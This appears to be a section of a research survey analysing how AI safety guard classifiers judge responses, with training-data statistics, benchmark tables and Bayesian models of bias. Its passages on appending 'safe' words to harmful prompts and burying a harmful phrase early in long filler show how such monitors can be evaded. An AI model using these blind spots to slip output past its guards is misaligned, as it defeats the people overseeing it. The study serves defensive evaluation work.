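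Tasawong and colleagues argue that when a response contains explicit instructions, misinformation or abuse, the harm is usually plain from the response itself, so a guard should rarely need the prompt.

### How two datasets define a safe response

BeaverTails and WildGuardMix both label the response within its exchange, but under different rules.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives each question and answer one joint label. The pair is safe only if annotators find no risk in any of 14 harm categories. Under its instructions, a good answer can remove the risk posed by an unsafe question. Several of the paper's examples are short answers. "I agree!" is unsafe after an antisemitic remark about global finance, and so is a qualified "yes" when the question is whether 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat.

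One rule makes the label depend on the prompt even when the response contains nothing objectionable. After a question that expresses prejudice, an answer is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice. A response that changes the subject would therefore be unsafe after a racist question but safe after a question about cooking. Read literally, the rule also makes a blank response to a prejudiced question unsafe. The rule belongs to only one of the 14 categories.

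Han and colleagues label prompt harm, refusal and response harm separately in WildGuardMix. For the test set, three annotators judged all three for each prompt and its response, and the majority label was used. Although they saw the whole exchange, the annotators agreed least on response harm, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.72 for refusal. GPT-4, which labelled much of the training data, also matched the human majority least often on response harm, at 82% of a sample, compared with 92% for prompt harm and 95% for refusal.

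In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) label intent and content separately because a joint label hides whether the person sought harm or the conversation contained it. They judge both over the full conversation, since a response that looks harmless alone can be harmful given the earlier turns.

### How often malicious prompts get harmful responses

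Mishra and colleagues compared prompt labels with response labels in all 41,944 prompt-response pairs from their seven open models. The prompt labels came from the source datasets. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent, and 1,535 responses (3.66%) were labeled harmful. The prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

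The prompt is informative despite this low agreement. About 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious, so agreement would have been about 47% even if every response had been safe. The published counts imply that roughly 6.7% of the responses to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with about 0.3% or less of the responses to benign prompts. A guard that copied the prompt's label onto the response would have caught about 96% of the harmful responses, but 14 of every 15 alarms would have been false.

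About 84% of the prompts labelled "malicious" come from datasets of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. An injection can get this label even if it calls for something harmless, such as a poem in place of a translation, so a safe response to it need not be a refusal. The finding that at least 93% of responses to malicious prompts were safe therefore doesn't measure how often models refuse harmful requests.

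The response label also depends on the prompt, because a response can comply with malicious intent only if the prompt expressed it. If a person asks how to buy a tiger and the model suggests robbing a zoo, the judge might not count the response as harmful. This could partly explain why almost no responses to benign prompts are labeled harmful.

The rate of unsafe responses to unsafe prompts also depends on how researchers build the dataset. For WildGuardTest, Han and colleagues told models to refuse some prompts and comply with others. Based on its label counts, up to 38% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuardTest could have an unsafe response, several times the rate in the newer corpus.

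Finally, a moderator can't tell from the prompt alone which model will fail. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts led to a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 led to one from all seven. On average, three of the seven models failed on each of the 509 prompts. A classifier that flagged every response to exactly these prompts would still be wrong on about 57% of those responses.

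### Classifiers with and without the response

Mishra and colleagues ran their test with and without the response on five classifiers, before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning always included the response. The classifiers were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, two detectors for malicious prompts (DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2) and a general decision model (LAYA). The table gives AUPRC, which would be about 0.036 for random scores.

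| Classifier | Untuned, prompt only | Untuned, with response | Tuned, prompt only | Tuned, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Before tuning, WildGuard gained the most from the response. Yet it also had the second-largest shift in the matched-pair test by Lek and colleagues. A guard can evidently draw most of its accuracy from the response and still let the prompt pull its verdict. (WildGuard's score without the response needs some caution. Han and colleagues trained it to answer "N/A" for response harm when there is no response, so the test may have demanded a verdict that it had learned not to give.)

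After tuning, four of the classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 from the prompt alone, more than ten times the random level, so prompts contain information about which responses will be harmful. Some of this information may be specific to this corpus, since a classifier could learn which styles of injection these seven models tend to follow. With the response, the same four classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71. Without it, their precision was between 0.46 and 0.49, meaning that more than half of what they flagged was safe. With it, their precision rose to between 0.58 and 0.64.

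The other four classifiers got plenty of information from the prompts, so Llama Guard 3's prompt-only score of 0.052 can't mean that the prompts were uninformative. Mishra and colleagues add that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better than any of the prompt-only runs.

The experiment didn't test the response alone, so it can't show how much the prompt adds once the response is visible. Sun and colleagues compared judging the response with and without the prompt, but on data chosen to need context. When Tasawong and colleagues hid the prompt from Llama Guard 3, false alarms fell and misses rose.

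### How far should the prompt move the verdict?

If a response looks equally typical of harmful and safe responses, the best estimate of the probability that it is harmful is the base rate. In this corpus, the base rate is about 6.7% after a malicious prompt and 0.3% after a benign one, a difference of roughly 6 points. The difference should be smaller if the response looks more typical of safe responses.

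Stronger evidence in the response changes the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the base-rate odds multiplied by how much more common the response's features are among harmful responses than among safe ones:

$$\frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{prompt, response})}{p(\text{safe} \mid \text{prompt, response})} = \frac{p(\text{harmful} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{safe} \mid \text{prompt})} \times \frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{harmful, prompt})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{safe, prompt})}$$

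If the last ratio is 20 in both cases, the probability of harm is 59% after a malicious prompt and 6% after a benign one, so at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict should depend on the prompt. If the ratio is 10,000, the probabilities are 99.9% and 97%, so the prompt hardly matters.

In the matched-pair test, the three guards with the largest shifts moved by about 21 to 39 points on safe responses. The base rates in this corpus could justify shifts that large only if many of those responses looked suspicious. A higher base rate could justify them more easily. WildGuardTest's maximum of 38% would justify a gap of up to 38 points even on a response that gave no evidence either way. But a guard calibrated to that rate will raise many false alarms on a model that usually answers safely.

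The prompt should also matter less as the response gets longer. With 30% of the response, the tuned classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full AUPRC. Llama Guard 3 went from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with 30% of it.

### Judges that use context too little

A classifier's verdict can change with the surrounding text even if the classifier doesn't use that text to interpret the response. Sun and colleagues ran Google's Perspective API on their context-dependent responses, first alone and then with the earlier message. Adding the message raised the API's F1 for unsafe responses from 11.5 to 57.7 but lowered its F1 for safe ones from 70.2 to 58.8. They attribute the improvement to toxic content in the earlier messages. With context, the API's overall F1 was 58.3, against 50.8 for random labels, so it was mostly failing to interpret the responses.

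Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 newer judges, ten general-purpose models and three built for safety. "Context" has a different sense in this paper, where it means explanatory notes and changed definitions of safety. The judges assess users' prompts in the main experiments and responses in a secondary test.

The notes explained unfamiliar terms, such as slang that appeared after the judges' training data ended. On 194 English prompts written around such terms, the correct notes raised F1 by an average of 0.06. On 779 prompts in four other languages, they did not consistently help, and the judges kept their verdicts on over 70% of the items. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most of the judges probably knew the regional terms already.

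The changed definitions are better evidence of rigidity. Under one version, every mention of self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive topic was unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. When Alloula and colleagues renamed the labels "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently follow much of the new definition, but the word "unsafe" kept them applying the old one.

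The effect looks weaker for responses. Under the two new definitions, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe items and accuracy on unsafe items) fell from 67.2% to 57.5% and 54.1% for prompts, but only from 72.6% to 68.9% and 68.4% for prompts with responses.

A judge can therefore be swayed too much by the prompt and still make too little use of context. A harmful prompt pushes the judge towards flagging what it was trained to flag, whereas a new definition of "unsafe" may conflict with that training. Unsafe prompts raised Llama Guard 4's false alarms in the matched-pair test, and the model also had trouble with a new definition. When Alloula and colleagues defined "unsafe" as any mention of a ball sport, most judges applied the rule with over 95% accuracy, but Llama Guard 4 did significantly worse.

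## Why does the verdict fall back on the prompt?

The most likely explanation is a correlation in the guards' training data, where unsafe responses mostly follow unsafe prompts. A guard therefore learns to rate a response as more likely to be unsafe when the prompt is unsafe. When the response contains little evidence either way, the verdict stays close to this prompt-based estimate. Researchers have also blamed the single-word verdict, the format that prompt and response classification share, and words that guards associate with harm. The evidence for these causes is weaker, and little of it comes from retraining a guard to see whether the problem goes away.

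### What training rewards

A guard learns from examples that each contain a prompt, a response and the correct verdict. For every example, training imposes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard gave to the correct verdict token. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the training responses to some kind of prompt are unsafe, and that the response itself tells the guard nothing. If the guard gives "unsafe" the same score *s* every time, its average penalty is

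$$-q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s)$$

This is smallest when *s* equals *q*. When the guard has no other information, training therefore pushes it to output the rate of unsafe responses to such prompts in its training data.

Most responses do carry information. By Bayes' rule, a response multiplies the odds from the prompt alone, *q*/(1 − *q*), by a factor *L*. This factor is the probability of that response among unsafe responses to the prompt, divided by its probability among safe ones. If blank responses are equally rare in both groups, *L* is 1 for a blank, and the guard's score is *q*.

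The following numbers are invented. Suppose 70% of the training responses to harmful prompts and 5% of those to harmless prompts are unsafe. The table shows the resulting probability of "unsafe" for four responses, using the same *L* after both prompts for simplicity.

| Response | *L* | After a harmful prompt | After a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank | 1 | 70% | 5% |
| A safe answer with few distinctive features | 1/5 | 32% | 1% |
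| A clear refusal | 1/50 | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Detailed instructions for a crime | 50 | 99% | 72% |

For the refusal after a harmful prompt, the odds are 70/30 divided by 50, or about 0.047, a probability of 4.5%. The prompt moves the score by 65 points when the response is blank, 31 points when it is mildly reassuring and 4 points when it is a clear refusal. Real guards show a similar decline, with Llama Guard 3's gap falling from 46.5 points with blank responses to 20.6 with real safe ones.

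### A good forecast and a wrong verdict

In this example, if the guard couldn't see the response, 70% would be its best estimate, based on the training data, of the chance that the response is unsafe.

But the guard has seen the response, which is a single space. A space contains nothing unsafe, so every correctly labelled blank is safe and the right value of *L* is zero. The guard behaves as if *L* were near 1 because its training included few blanks, if any, and it never learned that they are always safe. It misjudges the blank even if its estimate of *q* is accurate.

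The statistical explanation assumes that *L* is near 1 when the response is blank, but a neural network could just as well react to such unfamiliar input in some arbitrary way. The version of Llama Guard 3 that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned may have done so. Few responses in their corpus were harmful, so a guard that fell back on the training frequency should have given low scores when the response was missing. Their guard flagged nearly every pair, which fits the statistical explanation only if the threshold for flagging was very low.

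The estimate of *q* can also be wrong for the model the guard filters, since current models may give unsafe responses far less often than the models that generated the training data.

### How often training responses are unsafe

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counts the labels in two training sets that label prompts and responses separately: WildGuardMix and GR-Train, which was used to train the GuardReasoner family of guard models. The table adds the closest available figures for BeaverTails and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset.

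| Dataset | What the figure covers | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 21,286 responses to harmful prompts | 39.2% |
| GR-Train | 43,074 responses to harmful prompts | 47.8% |
| BeaverTails, smaller release | 30,207 responses to red-team prompts | 57.3% |
| BeaverTails, larger release | 333,963 labels on responses to red-team prompts | 55.4% |
| Aegis 2.0, test split | 852 responses to prompts of all kinds | 46.2% |

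These rates result largely from how researchers built the datasets. For WildGuardMix, Han and colleagues gave each of 17,821 synthetic prompts to a set of language models with an added instruction to refuse or to comply. The instruction to comply was "This request is nuanced but not harmful, so please comply." GPT-4 then labelled the responses, and the researchers kept one refusal and one compliant response for each prompt. So about half of the responses to harmful prompts are refusals, regardless of how often a deployed model would refuse.

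In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled safe, whereas 78% of the 10,635 compliant responses are labeled unsafe. This difference may explain WildGuard's result on the matched pairs better than the overall unsafe rate does. That rate is 39%, so a response that carried no information would stay below the 0.5 threshold. But a safe, helpful answer moved from a harmless prompt to a harmful one might look like compliance with the harmful prompt, which is usually labeled unsafe in the training data.

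For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, write at least three different responses to most prompts. The prompts come from collections meant to provoke unsafe answers, but the dataset labels the safety of each question and answer together, not of the prompt alone. If some prompts are harmless, the rate of unsafe responses to the harmful ones is probably somewhat higher than 55% to 57%.

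*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling method that ties the response's label more tightly to the prompt's. Human annotators gave each conversation one label. If most called it safe, both the prompt and the response counted as safe. If most called it unsafe, the prompt counted as unsafe and three language models voted on the response.

Under these rules, a prompt labeled safe can never have a response labeled unsafe. If a person asks how to buy a tiger and the model suggests robbing a zoo, the annotators should call the conversation unsafe, which gives the innocent question an unsafe label too. All 394 unsafe responses in the test split must therefore follow prompts labeled unsafe, so the rate of unsafe responses is at least 46.2% after those prompts and zero after prompts labeled safe. A guard trained only on this data would have no examples of an unsafe response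 to a prompt labeled safe.

### Comparing the rates with the scores on blanks

If a guard scores a blank response according to label frequencies in its training data, its scores should agree with those labels. The first Llama Guard allows a rough check. In the blank-response test, it gave "unsafe" an average probability of 71.0% after unsafe prompts and 37.9% after safe ones. Meta's red team had labelled 6,769 prompts unsafe and 7,228 safe. At those rates, about 7,545 of the responses to these prompts would be unsafe, and the red team counted 7,447.

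The match is close, but many other pairs of rates would give the same total. The 37.9% also looks high for responses to safe prompts, and Meta has not published the true rate for either kind of prompt.

If a guard gets no information from a blank prompt and response, its score should equal the overall share of unsafe responses in its training data. WildGuard's score of 22.3% is consistent with this, since its share is at least 22%. Llama Guard's score was 26.9%, well below its share of 53%. Llama Guard may treat a blank prompt as harmless, in which case the overall share is the wrong comparison.

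### Training a guard on the wrong labels

Ghosh and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the link between training labels and response verdicts. They trained a guard from Llama 3.1 8B on Aegis 2.0, then trained another version without the votes of the three language models. In that version, each response took the label of its conversation, which was also the prompt's label, so *q* effectively rose to 100% for unsafe prompts.

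F1 for response classification fell from at least 0.75 to 0.51 on WildGuardTest and from at least 0.79 to 0.52 on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming words. Prompt classification hardly changed, with an F1 of 0.79 on both of its test sets.

On WildGuardTest, the new response scores look more like those of a guard that copies the prompt's label than like the "random-chance" performance Ghosh and colleagues describe. If all 285 unsafe responses in the set are replies to its 754 unsafe prompts, a guard that copied the prompt's label every time would have a precision of 285/754 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.55. Flipping a coin would give an F1 of about 0.25. The observed F1 of 0.51 is about what copying prompt labels with some mistakes would give.

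This is strong evidence that a guard will learn whatever relation between prompts and response labels its training data contains. It is weaker evidence about ordinary guards, because many of the response labels in this version were wrong. It doesn't show that correct labels with a rate of 40% or 50% cause the shifts seen in the matched-pair test.

In an experiment closer to that case, from the same paper, Ghosh and colleagues added 5,200 safe responses to unsafe prompts to the training data. Gemma-2-27B wrote these responses under instructions to decline or redirect the request. The additions lowered the rate of unsafe responses after unsafe prompts, and the labels stayed sensible. With the full list of harm categories in the guard's instructions, F1 for responses rose from 0.85 to 0.88 on XSTest but fell from 0.77 to 0.76 on WildGuardTest. The additions also changed the variety of safe responses,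 and the researchers didn't test the guard on blanks or matched pairs. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one guard on correctly labeled data, vary the rate of unsafe responses after unsafe prompts, and measure the gap on blanks for each copy.

### The single verdict token

Lek and colleagues trace the problem to what guards learn to predict. A standard guard learns from one token per example, the verdict. It can reduce its training loss by using any feature that separates safe examples from unsafe ones, whether that feature comes from the prompt or the response. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that works on the training data but isn't what the task is about.

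In the notation above, the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates *L* and treats *q* as 50% for every prompt. If *L* were exactly 1 for a blank response, the guard would score it 50% after any prompt, with no gap between prompts.

LLaDA-Guard shifted less than most guards in the matched-pair test, but its base model and training data also differ from those of the other guards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training target. Leaving out *q* did not remove the prompt's influence, since LLaDA-Guard's average score still rose by 9.9 points after unsafe prompts. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma shifted less even though they predict a verdict token in the usual way, so predicting a single verdict token isn't enough to cause the fault.

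When Lek and colleagues made LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict token directly, its average F1 across BeaverTails and the XSTest responses fell from 0.88 to 0.79. However, they kept the weights they had trained for the other scoring method, which puts direct prediction at a disadvantage. They report no matched-pair result for this version. The proposed cause is plausible but still a conjecture. Testing it would require training two copies of the same model on the same examples, one to predict the verdict and one to explain the response, and then comparing their shifts.

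### One format for two tasks

A guard that gets nearly the same instructions for both tasks might confuse one with the other. Lek and colleagues suggest that this confusion contributes to prompt leakage, and that guards with a separate template for each task avoid it "by construction".

A separate template for responses makes the instruction clearer, but it can't guarantee that the guard judges the response rather than the prompt, because the template still includes the prompt.

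NemoGuard is also a doubtful example of separate templates. Its method comes from *AEGIS2.0*, where Ghosh and colleagues describe a single format in which the guard labels the prompt and then the response in one answer. WildGuard also labels both in one answer, yet the prompt changed its verdicts far more than NemoGuard's, so the shared format doesn't explain the difference.

Han and colleagues did vary the format during training, though for another purpose. They trained separate guards for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and compared them with WildGuard, which was trained on all three tasks together. The guard trained only on response harm had an average F1 of 76.4 on public benchmarks, against 82.4 for WildGuard. On WildGuardTest, it scored 74.8 and WildGuard scored 75.4.

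If confusion between tasks greatly reduced WildGuard's accuracy, the guard with only one task should have done better, especially on WildGuardTest, where most unsafe prompts have safe responses. It did worse, which is evidence against the shared format as a major cause. This evidence is indirect, because Han and colleagues measured accuracy and not how far the prompt moved the verdict. The statistical explanation predicts no improvement, because both guards learned from the same pairs of prompts and responses.

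### Words that guards associate with harm

A guard can sometimes recognize a harmful prompt from its vocabulary without working out what the person wants. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words in guards' training prompts that were unusually common under one label. They ranked each word *w* for each label *y* by a measure called local mutual information:

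$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The measure is high when a word is frequent and its presence makes the label more likely. In WildGuard's training data, the five entries most strongly tied to "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts there tend to be questions and harmful ones commands, such as "Write" or "Generate".

The researchers then built meaningless prompts by drawing between 1 and 100 words from the 100 most strongly tied to "harmful". WildGuard and NemoGuard generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen with prompts made of random words.

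They also added words tied to "safe" to the end of 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard let through as many as 135 of them and WildGuard 20. At their normal recall on this benchmark, the two guards would have let through about 40 and 5 respectively anyway. These tests left the rest of each prompt alone, so they are good evidence that vocabulary affects prompt verdicts.

A comparison of six guards on six benchmarks is harder to interpret. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where the safe prompts use much the same vocabulary as the safe prompts in its training data. Its precision was 39.9% on ORBench, where safe prompts contain twice as many "harmful" words as "safe" ones. But the safe prompts in WildGuardTest also lean towards "harmful" words, and precision there was 92.6%. The harmful prompts in XSTest mostly use "safe" words, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of them, so the guard doesn't rely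 on vocabulary alone.

Finally, Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted a weighted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. The table shows WildGuard's average results with this subtraction at full strength.

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
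|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| For words tied to "harmful" | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| For words tied to "safe" | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Removing the influence of "harmful" words prevented some false alarms but caused more misses, and removing the influence of "safe" words did the reverse. The keywords evidently helped the guard classify some prompts correctly and caused errors on others.

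All of these experiments concern prompt classification. Nobody in the study asked a guard to judge a response, so the effect of prompt keywords on response verdicts remains a conjecture. (Guards do learn surface cues from responses as well, as Feng and colleagues found.)

The keyword and statistical explanations are compatible. A guard could rely partly on keywords to decide that a prompt is harmful, and the training frequencies would then determine how much that decision affects the response verdict. A matched-pair test could check whether keywords have an effect by attaching the same safe response to two harmless prompts, one of them worded alarmingly, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. If the alarming wording raised the response's score, the prompt's vocabulary would be responsible, since neither prompt asks for anything harmful.

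## Do label order and surrounding text change the verdict?

The order and lettering of the answer options can change a verdict, and so can text irrelevant to safety, such as filler or an opening apology. Swapping the two answer letters cut one general-purpose model's false alarm rate from 97% to 33%. There is less evidence about how these changes affect guards when they classify responses, because most of these experiments used general-purpose models or had guards judge prompts.

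| What the researchers changed | What the models judged | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The letters of the two answers | Prompts and described actions | Four general-purpose models |
| Whether a guard writes one verdict or three | Prompts and responses | Versions of WildGuard |
| The place of a harmful phrase amid filler | Prompts | Guards |
| How much of the text is visible | Prompts | Guards |
| The wording of a response | Responses | Six guards |
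| The order of two responses, or an added apology | Pairs of responses | Eleven general-purpose models |

### Exchanging the letters of the two answers

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, turned about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks into two-option questions, where (A) meant "flag this content" and (B) "do not flag it". Hu then swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks. In a separate run, Hu reworded the instruction but kept the original letters.

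Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate, in percent. An asterisk marks a change from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Letters exchanged | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ethics | 100 / 0 | 42 / 17 | 93 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 68 / 21 | 36 / 12 | 45 / 24 |
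| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 21 / 0 | 16 / 3 | 24 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ethics | 12 / 47 | 20 / 25 | 12 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 12 / 27 | 6 / 33 | 13 / 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 34 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 35 / 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ethics | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46* | 30 / 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 6 / 30* | 30 / 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | XSTest | 9 / 16 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 4* |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ethics | 3 / 80 | 73 / 2* | 6 / 50 |
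| OLMo-2-7B | WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 31 / 9* | 17 / 24 |

Swapping the letters flipped the main error type in 4 of the 12 cases, and changing the instruction flipped it in 1 of 12. This count understates the effect, because a model that strongly favors one verdict can change a lot without its main error type flipping. Llama-3.1-8B's main error type never flipped, yet swapping the letters cut its false alarms on XSTest by 64 points. The swap also raised its average accuracy on the three benchmarks, with safe and harmful items weighted equally, from 52% to 76%, about level with OLMo-2-7B. Llama comes last by a wide margin in Hu's main ranking, which uses the original letters.

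The letters probably don't explain all of Llama's improvement. Rewording the instruction also cut its false alarms on XSTest, to 49%, so the original prompt may suit this model badly. The effect of the letters is clearer in Gemma-2-9B. Rewording changed its error rates by at most 5 points, but swapping the letters lowered its false alarms by about 20 points on every benchmark and raised its misses on Ethics by 40 points.

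OLMo-2-7B leaned towards (B) on two of the benchmarks. On Ethics, its error rates imply that it answered (B) for almost 90% of the items before the labels were swapped and about 85% afterwards, even though the swap reversed the meaning of (B). Hu attributes an answer-position bias to Gemma and OLMo, the two models that flipped. Llama's shifts are large enough that it may well have the same bias.

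Hu keeps the letters fixed so that every model gets the same question, but the comparison still isn't neutral because the same letters push Llama and Gemma towards flagging and OLMo mostly away from it. The dedicated guards in the benchmark, which answered in their own formats without letters, wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of safe items on average, against 33% for the general-purpose models. Part of that difference may come from the lettering.

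The test is limited as evidence about response classification because Hu didn't swap the labels of any dedicated guard, and none of the three benchmarks contains responses. The XSTest and WildGuard items are prompts, and the Ethics items describe actions that are morally acceptable or not. Hu's benchmark also includes prompt-response pairs from BeaverTails, but Hu left them out of the letter test.

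None of the studies cited here fills the gap. Alloula and colleagues renamed the labels "1" and "2" for judges that included safety models, but they also removed the mention of safety at the same time. Hu's test wouldn't work unchanged on a guard such as Llama Guard, which has no lettered options. A researcher could instead reverse the order in which the template mentions "safe" and "unsafe", then compare the verdicts on the same responses.

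### Letter bias and position bias

A model that picks (A) too often might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, call these token bias and position bias. They tested 20 models on exam-style questions. The accuracy of llama-30B rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

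To separate the two biases, they first shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C. Then they removed the letters and had the model choose between the answers themselves. They measured bias as the standard deviation in how often a model found the correct answer at each option, which would be zero without bias. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The bias therefore came mostly from the letters. Position still mattered for some other models, including llama-30B, but in no regular pattern. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order didn't help.

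Hu's exchange can't separate these causes if (A) stayed first in the list, as seems likely. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers and found that some models avoid option D, but it acknowledges the same limit. A third possible cause in Hu's case is that the model copied "(A)" from the prompt's example of the required answer format.

Zheng and colleagues treat the built-in preference and the content as separate factors that multiply. For two options, let *c* be the odds of flagging based on the content alone, and let *k* be the model's built-in odds of choosing (A) over (B). The odds of flagging are then

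$$k\,c \ \text{ if (A) means "flag"}, \qquad \frac{c}{k} \ \text{ if (B) means "flag"}$$

Suppose *k* is 3 and the content alone would give a 33% chance of flagging, so *c* is 1/2. The probability of flagging is then 60% with one arrangement of the letters and 14% with the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict depends on the arrangement whenever *c* is between 1/*k* and *k*. In this example, that includes any item with a 25% to 75% chance of being flagged on content alone. Outside that range, the arrangement changes the probability but not the verdict.

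This agrees with a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top choices is right. For each question, they looked for the order that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. Accuracy differed between the two by about 13 to 75 points across two OpenAI models and five sets of questions. Even where GPT-4 normally got 92.3% right, the gap was 13.1 points. These are extremes, since an ordinary test wouldn't use the worst order for every question. If the conjecture also holds for safety labels, label order would affect verdicts on borderline content most.

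One remedy is to ask twice, with the letters swapped, and average the two probabilities of "flag". In the example, this gives 37%, close to the 33% that the content alone supports. It also doubles the computation needed for each verdict.

### The order in which a guard writes its verdicts

WildGuard gives three verdicts in a fixed order: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. A language model bases each new token on all the text before it, including its own output. By the time WildGuard writes the third verdict, its input therefore includes its own "yes" or "no" on the prompt. If *x* is the exchange and *a*, *b* and *c* are the three verdicts in that order, then

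$$p(a,b,c \mid x)=p(a \mid x)\;p(b \mid x,a)\;p(c \mid x,a,b)$$

The joint probability of the verdicts can be split up in any order, so a guard with perfect probabilities would lose nothing by judging the prompt first. Real guards only approximate these probabilities. They also usually pick one word at each step, which discards any uncertainty about the earlier verdict.

This invented example leaves out the refusal verdict. A guard gives a 55% probability that the request is harmful. It would give an 80% probability that the response is harmful after writing "yes" for the request, and 10% after writing "no". Weighted over both possibilities, the probability that the response is harmful is 48.5%, just under the usual 50% threshold. But the guard writes "yes", the more likely word, and then scores the response at 80%, so a nearly even judgment of the request leads to a confident verdict that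 the response is harmful.

In WildGuard's training data, refusals of harmful prompts are always labelled "safe" and most other responses to such prompts are labelled "unsafe", so the earlier verdicts are good predictors of the last one. Once the guard has answered "yes" to whether the request is harmful and "no" to whether the response is a refusal, its training makes it much more likely to answer "yes" to whether the response is harmful. A mistake about the refusal could therefore lead to a mistake about harm.

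Han and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the training data or train a separate guard for each task, but they don't vary the label order. The single-task guards are still a useful comparison because each writes only one verdict and so has no earlier verdict to rely on. WildGuard writes the prompt verdict first, and joint training didn't improve it. Its F1 on WildGuardTest was 88.9, against 89.2 for a guard trained only on prompts. Joint training did improve the response verdict, which comes last, mostly on public benchmarks. The refusal verdict gained 1.3 points on WildGuardTest and lost 0.5 on XSTest.

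This pattern could arise because earlier verdicts help the later ones. But joint training could also have taught the model more about responses in general, regardless of verdict order, and these results fit both explanations. If earlier verdicts do help, they could raise overall accuracy and still mislead the guard on mixed pairs, where the prompt and the response deserve different labels.

Writing the prompt verdict first can't be enough to cause large shifts, because NemoGuard's published method uses that order and its verdicts hardly changed in the matched-pair test.

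Researchers could test directly, without retraining the guard, whether its verdict on the prompt affects its verdict on the response. They would keep the exchange fixed, insert "yes" or "no" as the prompt verdict, and measure how much the probability of a harmful verdict on the response changes. Reversing the label order would take more work, because the guard would have to be trained on the new format for the comparison to be fair.

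### A harmful phrase amid filler

Lek and colleagues tested whether the position of a harmful phrase in a prompt affects how well guards detect it. They placed the same phrase at the beginning, middle or end and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several guards lost a large part of their F1 score when the phrase came early in a long prompt. The researchers' own guard, LLaDA-Guard, stayed near its best score in every position.

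They blame the way most guards process text. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and the verdict comes at the end. LLaDA-Guard's base model can use the text on both sides of a token. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because LLaDA-Guard differs from the other guards in other ways too. The published curves divide each guard's F1 by its own peak, so they show how steady a guard is rather than how accurate, and a guard that did badly everywhere could still have a flat curve.

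The test covers only prompts. In response classification, the response normally comes after the prompt. If guards give more weight to later text there too, this order should help the response count for more than the prompt. The same tendency could make a guard miss harmful advice at the start of a long response that ends with harmless text.

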